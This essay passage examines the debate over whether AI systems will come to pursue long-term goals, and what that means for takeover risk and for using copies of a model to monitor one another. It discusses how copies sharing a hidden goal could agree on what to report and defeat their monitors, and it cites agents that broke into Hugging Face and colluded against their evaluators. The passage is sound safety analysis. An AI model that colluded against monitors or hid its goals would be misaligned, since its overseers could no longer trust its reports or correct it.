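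Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might accept his billion-dollar example and still be pessimistic. The necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may be unable to control which goals their systems end up with. Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one, a worry he shares. And training systems on long-term goals may work better.

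### Pressure towards longer horizons

Companies want results that take longer than a day or a week. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI for goals such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year, though he notes that this is much shorter-term than caring about the galaxies in the year five trillion.

Safety training may also lead models to care about long-term outcomes. Developers want a harmless model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and to avoid finishing a short task by a method that poisons the drinking water a century later. Carlsmith thinks people could sometimes prevent such outcomes by judging the long-term effects of a system's proposals themselves, in which case the system wouldn't need to care about those effects.

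In the 2022 discussion, one commenter worried that almost everyone might train systems on long-term goals even if doing so helped only as much as 50% more computation, unless developers, regulators and the public agreed that it was more dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that a company that always builds systems with the longest horizon it can manage will keep lengthening the horizon as its methods improve. As a more useful research programme, they suggested choosing a long task and trying to do it using only systems trained over a shorter horizon.

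Barak replied that long horizons make training harder and may bring smaller returns, so the most economical horizon could for a long time stay far shorter than a takeover would require. This is possible, but a company can create the pressures that Christiano described without training on decade-long outcomes, simply by penalising tampering that it discovers a few months late.

### How the 2022 picture has aged

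Reinforcement learning has moved past the very limited success that Barak and Edelman said it had outside games and other simple settings. Tillman (2026) argues that letting models do more computation while they answer has probably sped up general progress in AI. Models use the extra computation mainly for long written reasoning, which developers train by reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so early reasoning can get credit for a success that comes thousands of tokens later. The "blah" example doesn't cover this. The tasks still end within hours or days, so most of them are short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition.

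In 2022, a commenter offered to bet with Barak about whether AIs in 2026 would be able to work mostly on their own for long periods. Barak forecast that such an AI would be made of parts that each make progress people can understand. He said a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles through many short trips, and nobody would train it by rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles. The agents that run a simulated vending business for a year partly fit his description, since they make progress week by week. But the commenter's guess that training would include some reward for the final result has proved more accurate than the essay's description of training on one token at a time.

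Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, returned to the subject in July 2026 in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on his blog Windows on Theory. He describes an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and whose reasoning took 125 pages to summarize. He concludes that it can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". In the terms of the 2022 essay, though, its goal was short-term, because mathematicians can judge a proof as soon as they have it. The result is evidence that the model can plan deeply, but it doesn't settle how far ahead the model's goals extend.

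He now argues for reassurance mostly from how models behave. He says current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures at a task are related to that task. They may misread it, cheat at it or pursue it too eagerly, but they don't generally pretend to do it while pursuing a long-term goal of their own. He doesn't rule out that this could change as models become more capable.

In forum comments that summer, Barak explained why this matters for safety. Developers regularly use one copy of a model to monitor another, though a professor would be unwise to let one twin supervise the other's exam. He says the monitoring works because each copy does the task in its own instructions. If all copies shared a hidden goal, they could agree on what to report, and adding more monitors would not help.

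The agents that broke into Hugging Face helped one another against their evaluators, but they had similar tasks and apparently wanted good results in the same test. A monitor has a different task, so the incident doesn't refute Barak. It still shows that copies can cooperate in ways their developers forbid without sharing any long-term goal, and a monitor that reads their messages might start cooperating too.

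Barak names two developments that would undermine his view. Models might start to behave in ways that only a persistent long-term goal could explain, and pursue the same goal whether they were acting, monitoring or doing anything else. Or companies might replace many agents that each know a little with a single system that knows everything and talks to everyone, which he thinks would be a bad idea. The first would be hard to detect if the models were careful, and he accepts that testing for hidden goals will get harder as models become better at recognising their situation. He therefore wants developers to monitor models throughout training, to have a chance of noticing such a goal before a model is good at hiding it.
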